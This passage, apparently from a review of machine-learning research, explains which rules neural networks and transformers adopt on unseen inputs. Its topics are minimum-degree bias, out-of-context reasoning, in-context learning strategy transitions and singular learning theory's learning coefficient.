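*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) works out which formula a network will adopt in such cases. The network trains on all the inputs in one part of the domain until it fits them, and is tested only on the rest. There is no sampling error, so the result depends entirely on the inductive bias. For XOR, the theory predicts x₁ + x₂ − 1, a rule it derives from the training data without anyone having to propose candidates first.

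### Functions as sums of products

We can write any function of d inputs with values ±1 as a weighted sum of products of those inputs:

f(x) = Σ f̂(T)·χ_T(x).

Here T runs over all subsets of the inputs, and χ_T(x) is the product of the inputs in T (or 1 if T is empty). The coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x)·χ_T(x) over all possible inputs. For example, the majority of three votes is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The degree of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies, so this function has degree three.

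The *degree profile* of a function lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. For the majority function it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). To compare two functions, we find the first entry where their profiles differ, and the function with the smaller entry counts as simpler. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the simplest function that fits all the training data. There is always exactly one, because if two different functions tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a lower profile.

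For two cues a and b that always agree with the label, the minimum-degree interpolator is (a + b)/2. It outputs 0 on the two inputs where the cues disagree, so the theory predicts a tie, which any small difference between the cues could break. All inputs have the same size in this theory, so it cannot represent one cue being more available than the other.

### Three voters

Now suppose a network has to learn the majority function, but voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. At least one of the factors in (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then always zero. Every function that fits the data therefore has the form

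(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 + (p + q·x₃)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

where p and q can be any numbers. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ the coefficient q − 1/2, so q = 1/2 eliminates the only term of degree three. The term x₁x₂ has the coefficient p, and p = 0 makes the degree-two part as small as possible. What remains is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | In training? | Majority | Predicted function |
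|---|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | +1 or −1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| one +1, one −1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| one +1, one −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| both −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| both −1 | −1 | no | −1 | −3 |

If we read only the sign, the predicted rule is "+1 if voters 1 and 2 both vote +1, and otherwise whatever voter 3 votes". It is right on half of the unseen inputs. Most people would probably find the majority rule simpler, since it treats all three voters alike, but the degree profile doesn't measure symmetry.

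### Why gradient descent avoids high degrees

Abbe and colleagues prove their main result for random feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second trains from zero. As in ordinary linear regression, gradient descent then finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

In a model with d inputs, a typical random feature contains only a small amount of each product, and the squared coefficient of a product of k inputs is of order 1/dᵏ. To produce high-degree terms, the second layer therefore needs large weights. Apart from constants, the sum of squared weights that a function requires is

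Σ f̂(T)²·d^|T|,

where |T| is the number of inputs in the product. With 40 inputs, of which only the three votes matter, this sum is 16,030 for the majority function and 860 for the predicted one. As d grows, the highest degree dominates the comparison, which is why the degree profile starts with it.

The theorem holds as the number of features and then the number of inputs go to infinity. The correct rule must depend on only a fixed number of inputs, and the features must respond to products of every relevant degree. Features that square their input don't meet the condition on features, because they contain single inputs and products of two in similar amounts. ReLU features meet it only partly. When x₀ was always +1 in training, a model with ReLU features gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal weight, although the first has a lower degree.

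A random feature model with very many features is a form of kernel regression, so this theorem doesn't cover networks that learn features. Abbe and colleagues also have proofs for two kinds of linear network in which all the weights train: diagonal networks with at least two layers, and fully connected networks with exactly two. In these proofs the correct rule is linear, and one input is always +1 in training. Suppose the rule is 2 + 3x₁. With x₁ fixed at +1, the label is always 5, and the network could produce it with a constant, with x₁ or with a mixture of the two. If the starting weights are tiny, the constant in the last layer grows at full speed from the start, while the weights connected to x₁ grow slowly at first. By the time those weights are large enough to matter, the constant is already nearly 5. The network therefore still outputs about 5 when x₁ is −1, although the correct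 answer is −1.

The proof for fully connected networks also requires the last layer to start with larger weights than the first. For deeper networks, the result is a conjecture that an experiment on a four-layer network supported.

### Experiments with transformers

There is no such proof for transformers, but Abbe and colleagues tested a 12-layer transformer in which every position can attend to every other. They trained it on all the allowed combinations of 15 inputs, then calculated the coefficients of the function it learned, averaged over ten runs. On XOR, the result was close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. In another task, three inputs always multiplied to +1 in training, so the product of any two equalled the third. The correct rule was a weighted sum of products of two inputs, but the transformer learned single inputs in place of the products.

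The experiment with three voters also included 37 irrelevant inputs. The random feature model learned the predicted function, and the transformer came close to it. A fully connected network with four hidden layers kept more of the term x₁x₂x₃, as did a very wide two-layer network scaled so that it learns features (a "mean-field" network). None of the four recovered the majority rule.

Abbe and colleagues call this remainder a leak. For XOR, every function that fits can be written with a leak α, as

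(1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + α·x₁x₂,

and on the missing combination it equals −3 + 4α. The leak has to exceed 0.75 before the sign is correct. Higher learning rates increased the leak in the fully connected network, but it stayed below 0.5 at every rate that allowed stable training, so the network would still have given the wrong sign.

The bias is also weaker when the rule depends on nearly all of the inputs. A transformer had to learn the product of four inputs, one of which was always +1 in training. When there were no other inputs, it almost recovered the full product. With a few irrelevant inputs added, it soon went back to learning the product of only three. For random features, the formula suggests this pattern, since the penalties for neighbouring degrees differ by a factor of d.

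Causal masking can matter even more. It lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in language models that generate text. Abbe and colleagues trained causally masked transformers, without explicit position information, on the product of two of 16 inputs. When the first two inputs were the relevant ones and the first was always +1, the leak was 0.55. When the second was always +1 instead, there was practically no leak. Freezing the last input gave 0.47, and no other placement gave more than 0.15. Adding explicit position information reduced the largest leak to 0.17. The theory doesn't account for where an input stands in the sequence, so it could not have predicted these differences.

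In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated several of the tasks. An ordinary transformer got 0% of the unseen XOR inputs right, as the minimum-degree interpolator does. For three voters it averaged 60% over five runs, compared with the 50% the interpolator would get. The standard deviation was 22 percentage points, so the theory predicts the average here better than it predicts the result of any single network.

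Ma and colleagues then changed the architecture by adding an adjustable mask to the attention. When the mask initially favoured the combinations of inputs relevant to the task, the transformer got 100% of the unseen inputs right in both tasks. Masks with random or uniform starting values didn't produce this improvement. When the researchers put the same attention pattern into the ordinary starting weights instead, training erased it, and accuracy on unseen XOR inputs remained at 0%. To set up the successful masks, someone had to know which inputs belong together, which is already a good part of the rule.

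Abbe and colleagues changed the bias in another way. They arranged the inputs in a circle, and the label was the sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring inputs. Training never included examples in which the first three inputs were all −1, and the transformer replaced only the product of those three with lower-degree terms. Penalizing the transformer when reordering the inputs changed its output restored most of that product and reduced the test error from 8.14 to 0.95.

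*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related theorem about transformers before training. It concerns a function's sensitivity, which is the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped alone. When there are enough inputs, a transformer with random weights is certain to have some combination of inputs on which no single flip changes the answer. The paper also reports that this bias towards low sensitivity persists after training. Low sensitivity and low degree often go together, but the rule "repeat the first input" has degree one even though flipping the first input always changes its answer. The sensitivity theory predicts that transformers cannot effectively learn this rule, whereas the degree profile ranks it among the simplest. A forecast for long inputs therefore depends on which measure of simplicity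 applies.

### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, let the inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1. The label was again the product of two inputs, at least one of which was always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is still x₁ + x₂ − 1, but a transformer ended up very close to

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2.

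This degree-four polynomial equals the smaller of the two inputs on all nine possible pairs of values, so the transformer had learned to take the minimum. That rule is easy to state even though its polynomial looks complicated, and someone ranking rules by degree could easily overlook it. On (−1, −1), the transformer outputs −1, while the product is 1 and the minimum-degree interpolator gives −3.

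With a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but the transformer again seemed to be learning a function of at least degree two. Pushkin and colleagues also trained longer than Abbe and colleagues did, and leave open whether stopping earlier would strengthen the preference for low degrees.

Random feature models can also break the rule. In one example, the label and the input x₁ were both always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, but a model with (1 + z)² features learned 0.4x₁ + 0.6. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree result still holds if the random weights in the features are scaled down towards zero. It also holds if the possible input values are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the simplest case, which helps explain why the theory works so well for yes-or-no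 inputs.

### Longer inputs

Networks often fail on problems longer than those in their training data, even when the same procedure would solve both. Success on longer problems is called *length generalization*. Abbe and colleagues explain one such failure for parity, the product of all the inputs. An input of +1 has no effect on a product, so they treat the number of −1s as the length of the problem.

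Suppose training includes only inputs with at most r −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one polynomial of degree r or less fits these data. For an input with s −1s, it equals

1 − 2s + 4·C(s, 2) − … + (−2)ʳ·C(s, r),

where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of s. This equals the parity as long as s is at most r. For r = 6, the polynomial is correct on every input with up to six −1s, but with seven it gives 127 instead of −1. With 15 inputs in total, its average squared error over all inputs is more than nine million.

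A fully connected network has a leaky bias, so its errors can be less extreme. When Abbe and colleagues trained one on the parity of 15 inputs, it learned less of the full product and more of the low-degree terms as they reduced the maximum length of the training examples. They also made use of the bias by training a network on short examples first and then on longer ones. This network learned the parity of 30 inputs, whereas ordinary training failed with up to 100,000 examples.

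*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no learning method can extend every possible rule correctly from short problems to long ones. It also shows that "minimum degree" means different things in different architectures, because each builds its functions from its own basic components. A degree computed from products of single inputs may therefore be the wrong measure for a given network.

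They show this with a simplified attention layer in which attention depends only on positions. If the layer has separate weights for each position, training on sequences of up to five items leaves the sixth position's weights at zero. If the weights depend on the distance between two positions instead, the weight for "two places back" applies at every position, including new ones. The layer can then handle longer sequences, provided the rule uses only distances that occurred in training.

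Results with real transformers are less tidy. Chen and colleagues trained one to copy strings of one to five symbols, and another to add four-digit numbers written without padding. Knowing only the distances between symbols was not enough to handle strings of six to ten symbols or five-digit numbers, because the distance between matching digits varied with the length of the numbers. The researchers then designed a method that compares each symbol's distance from markers such as the plus sign, which succeeded at both tasks. The theory helped them choose an architecture, but they also needed to know how the task was laid out.

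Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which including a tiny share of long sequences in training greatly improved length generalization. The long sequences rule out the simplest rules that would otherwise fit the training data, much as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

Writing out intermediate steps is another way to avoid high degrees. The parity of 15 inputs has degree 15, but each step of computing it, which multiplies a running result by the next input, has only degree 2. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) explains formally why such step-by-step reasoning helps with high-degree rules, although it analyzes an idealized learner.

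### A new person in a known city

Language models face unseen combinations whenever they learn something about a new person. Suppose a model's training data include where a number of people live and, for some of them, which language they speak. Everyone in Paris whose language is given speaks French. If the model has read only that Alice lives in Paris, will it conclude that she speaks French too? The data fit both the rule "people in Paris speak French" and a list of the particular people who do. Researchers call inferences like the one about Alice *out-of-context reasoning*, because the model has to combine facts from its training data that do not appear in the prompt.

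Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, study it in a transformer with a single attention layer. The prompt consists of a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "speaks". An attention layer normally contains a value matrix and an output matrix, and their product W determines how much each word in the prompt raises the score of each possible answer. If the layer pays equal attention to both words, the score of an answer is

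W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation).

Theorists often replace the two matrices with a single merged one, because this simplifies the mathematics and the layer can still represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues found that merging the matrices changes what the layer learns. They used 80 people and 20 pairs of facts, assigning each pair to four people. Only one of the four appeared in training with both facts. Both versions of the layer fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices also gave the correct second fact for the other 60 people.

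### Two ways to keep weights small

The difference comes from the implicit bias. Language models train with a classification loss, so their weights keep growing and only the proportions settle. Under the assumptions of Huang and colleagues' theorem, these proportions approach those of the smallest weights that give every correct answer in the training data a lead of at least 1 over every wrong answer. For the merged matrix, "smallest" means the smallest sum of squared entries. With two matrices, the squares of both count, and the smallest possible sum for a given product W is twice the *nuclear norm* of W, which is the sum of its singular values, or mode strengths. Minimising the nuclear norm favours a few shared patterns over many separate ones.

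A reduced version of the task shows what this does. Let p people appear in training with both Paris and French, and k people with Paris only:

| | p people seen with both facts | k people seen with Paris only |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

Here each number is the weight from a person to an answer, and the training data say nothing about x. The sum of squares is

2p + k + kx²,

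which is smallest at x = 0, where the layer makes no inference. The square of the nuclear norm is

2p + k + kx² + 2√(pk)·|1 − x|.

The last term is smaller when the two rows are more alike, and it pulls x away from zero. The minimum is at x = √(p/k), or at x = 1 if p is larger than k.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the full task. The correct second fact leads every other answer by at least √(p/k), with this bound capped at 1. If 20% of the people appear with both facts, then p/k = 1/4 and the lead is at least 0.5, half of what the training examples require. With 1%, the bound is still about 0.1. Any share above zero gives a positive lead, and because the weights keep growing, even a small lead eventually produces a confident answer. In practice, training stops, so a very small share might not be enough.

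The theorem for separate matrices assumes fixed attention. For the merged matrix, Huang and colleagues also analyze attention that is trained from uniform weights. They prove that the layer then never does better on the new people than choosing at random among the possible second facts.

### True and invented links

The bound depends on the numbers of people, not on what the two facts mean. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer will extend an invented link as readily as a true one. If everyone in Paris for whom both facts are given happens to write code in Java, the model should predict that Alice does too.

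Huang and colleagues tested this on five open language models from 2024, each with seven to nine billion weights. They fine-tuned them on made-up names, with five pairs of facts in each experiment. The training data gave the first fact for everyone and the second for 20% of the people, which came to four people per pair. The test asked for the second fact about the other 80%. The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank, and averaged the rank of the answer that the link implied:

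| Model | City and its true language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

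Random guessing among all ten answers would average 4.5, and guessing among only the five answers of the right kind would average 2. By the stricter standard of 2, the models extended the invented link in 17 of the 20 cases, several of them almost perfectly. This supports the main prediction and could explain why models sometimes produce false statements after they learn new facts.

However, every model did better with the true link than with any invented one, which the theory doesn't predict. Huang and colleagues suggest that true links are easier to learn because they match what the models learned in pretraining. Their one-layer transformer has no pretraining, so the theory can't predict how much earlier learning will interfere with learning a new link. The effect can be considerable. When the new data paired cities with the wrong languages, Qwen-2 ranked the implied answer no better than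 chance on average, and its results varied widely between runs.

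## Can fit and complexity together forecast a transformer's strategy?

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. For example, if the prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth. A model could do this by recognizing a task from its training or by working the task out from the examples. These strategies can give very different answers on a task that never occurred in training.

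### Recognizing a task or working it out

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the regression problem that Turnbull and Simon later analysed with kernels. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w, and the prompt gives up to 16 inputs x, each with the answer w·x plus some noise. The training tasks again come from a fixed set.

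The memorizing strategy, which is best on the training tasks, averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the prompt better. Ridge regression, which is best on new tasks, estimates w from the prompt alone and shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero. Suppose each task is a single number w, and the training set contains only w = 1 and w = −1. The prompt shows the input 1 ten times, each time with the answer 0.5, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The memorizing strategy then puts almost all the weight on w = 1, the nearer of the two training tasks, while ridge regression estimates w as 0.49.

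Raventós and colleagues found that their transformer behaved like the memorizing strategy with up to about 64 training tasks and moved towards ridge regression with more. They located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a transformer with eight layers. More training sequences per task brought the transformer closer to memorizing below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while extra layers or wider internal representations raised it.

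Below the threshold, generalization can appear and then fade. The small transformer first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The training step at which it came closest grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so with four times as many tasks, this step came about 1.9 times later.

Memorizing always fits the training data at least slightly better than ridge regression does, so the two strategies are not quite data-consistent rules. A theory has to explain why a transformer would keep using ridge regression when memorizing would give a lower training loss.

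### The odds between two strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Their memorizing predictor, M, knows the D tasks in the training set. Their generalizing predictor, G, knows only the distribution that the tasks came from. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of M is

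η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β.

The term γN^(1−α)ΔL is the evidence from the training data. ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. An ideal Bayesian learner would add ΔL to the log odds at every step, which comes to NΔL after N steps. Neural networks learn less from each example. Their loss tends to follow a power law, falling in proportion to 1/N^α, and summing this over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence. The constant γ sets the scale. In the derivation it depends on the predictor's loss, but Wurgaft and colleagues treat it as a single number.

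The term ΔK^β, defined as ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), penalizes complexity. K is a predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Before training, a predictor has a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where the exponent β allows for the difference between a program's length and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by file compression. They write each predictor as a short Python program, add any tables of numbers it needs, compress the result with four standard programs and take the smallest file size. M needs a table of all its tasks, so its file grows with D, while G's does not.

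The transformer's predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors' outputs. M has the share 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and G has the rest. For γ = 1, α = 0.5 and ΔL = 0.01, the formula gives these results:

| Training steps N | Evidence term | Share of M if the complexity term is 5 | Share of M if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 250,000 | 5 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 490,000 | 7 | 88% | 4.7% |
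| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.3% | 50% |

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalizes. The evidence keeps growing, and M takes over at

N* = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

With these numbers, the switch comes at 250,000 steps, and doubling the complexity term moves it to 1,000,000. Adding tasks makes M's file longer and the two predictors' answers more alike, which reduces ΔL. Both changes delay the switch, so the number of steps before it should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If ΔL becomes small enough, the transformer will still be generalizing at the end of any realistic training run.

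### Seventy-two maps

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression and two other problems. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the transformer predicts the next ball from those already drawn. M infers which known urns could have produced the draws, while G counts the colours and adds one to each count. In the classification problem, the prompt shows labelled items and then a noisy copy of one of them. M outputs the item's label learned in training, while G copies the label from the prompt.

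The researchers trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, varying prompt length, task size and the width of the feedforward layers, which process each position separately. This produced 72 maps, each showing how the transformer's behaviour changed during training across 11 runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted α, β and γ on 80% of the points and held back the other 20%. The formula matched the transformers' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. Without α, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

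The prediction about fading generalization also held up fairly well. In the urn problem, the time of the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. Seeing the switch required 2 million training steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. The last two switches departed from the predicted curve because the transformers moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula implies.

This experiment used a learning rate that fell gradually. With a constant learning rate, transformers often stopped partway between the two predictors. But lowering the rate didn't always help. In regression, a run that raised the rate over the first 500 steps before lowering it followed the predicted curve, but a run that raised it over the first 5,000 steps did not. The formula doesn't account for how the learning rate changes during training.

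Transformers with wider feedforward layers memorized more, which fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger networks have a higher threshold. In the formula, β fell exponentially as width grew. The formula doesn't explain why width matters, since β is fitted. But one could fit β in narrow networks, extrapolate the trend and forecast how a much wider network will behave, which would be a harder test than fitting each width separately.

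Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that a transformer above the threshold will keep generalizing however long it trains. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their transformers got closer to ridge regression throughout 100,000 training steps, but they approached the memorizing predictor even faster. On this view, the threshold depends partly on how long researchers train the model.

### How much of this is a forecast?

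The formula requires the transformer's outputs, though not its weights, because α, β and γ are fitted to those outputs. Small errors in these constants can greatly change the predicted time of the switch. Suppose the compressed files for M and G are 10,000 and 4,000 bits long. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 then increases the complexity term from 2.6 to 8.5, which delays the switch about tenfold if α = 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues also used the trained transformers' outputs to decide how early in training the formula applies, since an untrained network resembles neither predictor.

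They supplied both candidate strategies themselves. They expect adding more would be straightforward, but so far the formula ranks only M and G. They also acknowledge that they checked the fit only on sequences from training tasks. M and G can differ on those sequences, especially when there are few training tasks, but they differ much more clearly on new tasks. The transformers were also small, with internal representations of only 64 numbers.

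For goals like those in CoinRun, the complexity estimate matters most. If two rules fit the training data equally well, ΔL is zero and N drops out of the formula. The formula then favours the rule with the shorter program, however long training lasts. Three of the classification maps were close to this case. With few tasks, M and G had similar losses and their files were about equally long, so the formula barely favoured either, but the transformer clearly favoured M. To make the formula match, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's file by 5 in those three maps. Copying a label from a noisy match takes little Python code, but it may be hard for a transformer to learn. An analysis based on singular learning theory produced a similar formula whose complexity measure depends on the architecture.

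In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) apply the same trade-off to shortcuts. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and corrections for its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 11% of the training examples, while the core rule takes 1,000 bits and is wrong on 3%. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.50 bits per example, and correcting the core rule takes 0.19. The core rule therefore gives the shorter total description with more than about 2,900 examples. More data can also do harm, because it can make a complicated but unreliable cue worth describing. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor. But if the shortcut is never wrong in training, the shortest description still uses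 the shortcut no matter how many examples there are.

### The choice of tasks

Turnbull and Simon's kernel theory explains the same transition without fitting any constants to training curves, and also predicts the error on new tasks. In this theory, the number of tasks matters only indirectly, because a large random set of tasks resembles a normal distribution more closely than a small one.

If this is right, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that they averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorized the four after a billion training sequences. The part of the solution that the network learns first recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of a new task, where L is the number of examples in the prompt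 and d is the number of dimensions. That is 96% for the long prompts used here, which had 96 examples, but only 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions.

Their transformer experiments are also hard to explain with the compression formula. Lighter tails in the distribution of tasks delayed memorization, but two symmetric sets of 256 tasks should compress to similar sizes, so the formula could explain the different outcomes only if ΔL also differed considerably.

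### Strategies that race

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the network's internal workings in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. (Reddy is also one of Wurgaft's co-authors.) Each task is a random process that moves between ten states, with its own probabilities for each move. A transformer can memorize the processes or generalize to new ones, and it can do either by counting single states or pairs of consecutive states, which makes four strategies.

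The transformers first learned to generalize from single states. They then memorized when there were fewer than about 94 processes, and suddenly learned to generalize from pairs when there were more. At 94 processes, some networks soon learned to generalize from pairs, while others that differed only in their random seed had not done so after 50,000 steps. A formula that mixes two predictors in fixed proportions cannot represent this split between seeds.

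Gibson and colleagues attribute the split to a race between circuits, which are groups of connected parts that each carry out one strategy. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, which leaves the other with a weaker training signal. To test this, they slowed learning in the part of the network that detects pairs, and the threshold roughly doubled, although the data, the architecture and the available strategies stayed the same. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of the process that had produced each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold. The effect of slowing one circuit would not show up in ΔL or in the compressed file sizes of the original strategies, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for it only if its constants were refitted.

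Gibson and colleagues derived how long a simplified transformer takes to form the circuit that generalizes from pairs. For long sequences of length L, the time is proportional to L/ln L, so the circuit should take about 1.8 times as long to form with 512 states as with 256. The pattern held in simulations with plain gradient descent, but the theory doesn't cover more elaborate optimizers. Forecasting the threshold of 94 would also require knowing how fast the model memorizes, which this calculation doesn't provide.

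With more than 94 processes, generalization could still fade later. The delay before it faded grew so steeply with the number of processes that Gibson and colleagues extrapolated a second threshold at about 7,000, above which the network should generalize indefinitely. They think the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve that many processes. A separate estimate, based on the share of processes the network memorized, put this limit at about 5,000. The lower and upper thresholds could explain why some experiments pointed to a race and others to limited capacity.

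### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found an unexpected strategy. Their prompts show two handwritten characters with labels, followed by another drawing of one of those characters. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so a transformer can either copy the label from the prompt or remember it. To tell which it was doing, they swapped the two labels in the prompt. The transformer mostly gave the label from the prompt early in training, but later gave the one it had learned.

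But the transformer still relied on the prompt, since its accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label didn't appear there. It had learned to find the remembered label among those in the prompt, regardless of which character the label was next to. This hybrid and plain copying both give the right answer on the training prompts, and a theory limited to copying and pure memorization would not have predicted the hybrid.

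The two strategies also help each other. They share a second layer, and the transformer switches between them by changing what its first layer attends to. A new transformer made little progress on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a transformer that had already learned the hybrid. The rival strategy therefore made copying easier to learn, an effect that a formula that scores each strategy separately leaves out.

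Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which copying develops faster but the hybrid eventually fits slightly better. They chose its constants by hand to reproduce the original result, so the model did not predict that result in advance. However, it suggested that copying should last if it fitted just as well as the hybrid. They tested this by putting exactly the same drawing in the prompt and in the question, which made the match easier to find. Copying then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in one with 12 layers.

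## Does the shape of the loss landscape favour some rules?

The size of a compressed Python file is a rough guide to how hard a rule is for a transformer. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity in the network's weights instead. It starts from the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as coordinates, the solutions lie in valleys, and some valleys are flat in many more directions than others.

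### Directions that matter

A linear network with ten inputs and one hidden unit has eleven weights, and its output is b(a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀x₁₀). If the correct output is always zero, setting b to zero is enough, and the other ten weights can take any value. If the correct output is a particular nonzero weighted sum of the inputs, each product baᵢ has to equal the coefficient of xᵢ in that sum. The weights can then vary only by multiplying b by some factor and dividing every aᵢ by the same factor.

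The *learning coefficient* λ expresses this difference as a number. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. If the loss rises like a bowl in all d directions, λ is d/2, and each completely flat direction reduces it by ½. In the example, λ is 0.5 for the zero rule and 5 for the weighted sum. Making the tolerance ε a hundred times smaller leaves a tenth of the volume around the zero rule, but only a ten-billionth of the volume around the weighted sum. Where flat valleys cross or the loss rises more slowly than in a bowl, λ can be lower than a simple count of directions suggests.

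### Loss against complexity

Watanabe's results describe a Bayesian learner, which begins with a probability distribution over all weight settings and then favours those that fit the data. After n examples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average loss per example and log is the natural logarithm. As in the perceptron calculations, the region with the lowest free energy dominates. The difference between two free energies is the logarithm of the odds between the regions.

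Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 60:

| Examples n | F for A | F for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 424 | A |
| 10,000 | 292 | 653 | A |
| 50,000 | 1,108 | 1,149 | A |
| 60,000 | 1,310 | 1,260 | B |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,691 | B |

Solution A, which is simpler but less accurate than B, is more probable until the learner has seen about 54,500 examples, after which B is more probable. The switch is sharp, with A about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as B at 50,000 examples and B about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable as A at 60,000.

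If both solutions fit equally well, the terms with L cancel and the solution with the lower λ is favoured at every n for which the formula holds. More data strengthens the preference. If one solution has λ = 10 and the other has λ = 12, the odds in favour of the first are n² to one, which is a million to one after 1,000 examples and a trillion to one after a million examples.

A region also contains weight settings that follow its rule only approximately. More data eliminates the poorer approximations, and a region with a high λ loses a larger share of its volume. The odds between two regions can therefore change as examples are added, even though Bayes' rule leaves the odds between two exact rules unchanged as long as both fit the data.

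The learning coefficient λ cannot always distinguish between rules that fit the data equally well. If a learner computes w₁a + w₂b from two cues that always agree, and trains with squared error, its loss depends only on w₁ + w₂. Only one direction in weight space affects the loss, so λ is ½ at every solution, whether the learner follows cue a, cue b or a mixture. The outcome depends on terms that the formula leaves out, such as how the learner spread its probability over the weights before it saw any data.

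### Measuring λ in trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ for most networks, so researchers estimate it. They start at the trained weights and run noisy training, with an added force that pulls the weights back towards the starting point. To get the estimate, they multiply the average rise in loss by the number of examples and by a factor that sets the noise level. In a bowl-shaped region every direction adds ½ to the estimate, while flat directions add nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on networks' internal workings, that these estimates can differ between models with similar training losses.

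Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. To check the estimates independently, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. A solution in a flat region should tolerate coarser rounding. Over a large part of training, the coarsest rounding a model tolerated closely followed its estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98. But the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings, and the true values for large transformers are unknown. The experiment measures the complexity of the whole model, so it doesn't compare two rules that the model might have learned.

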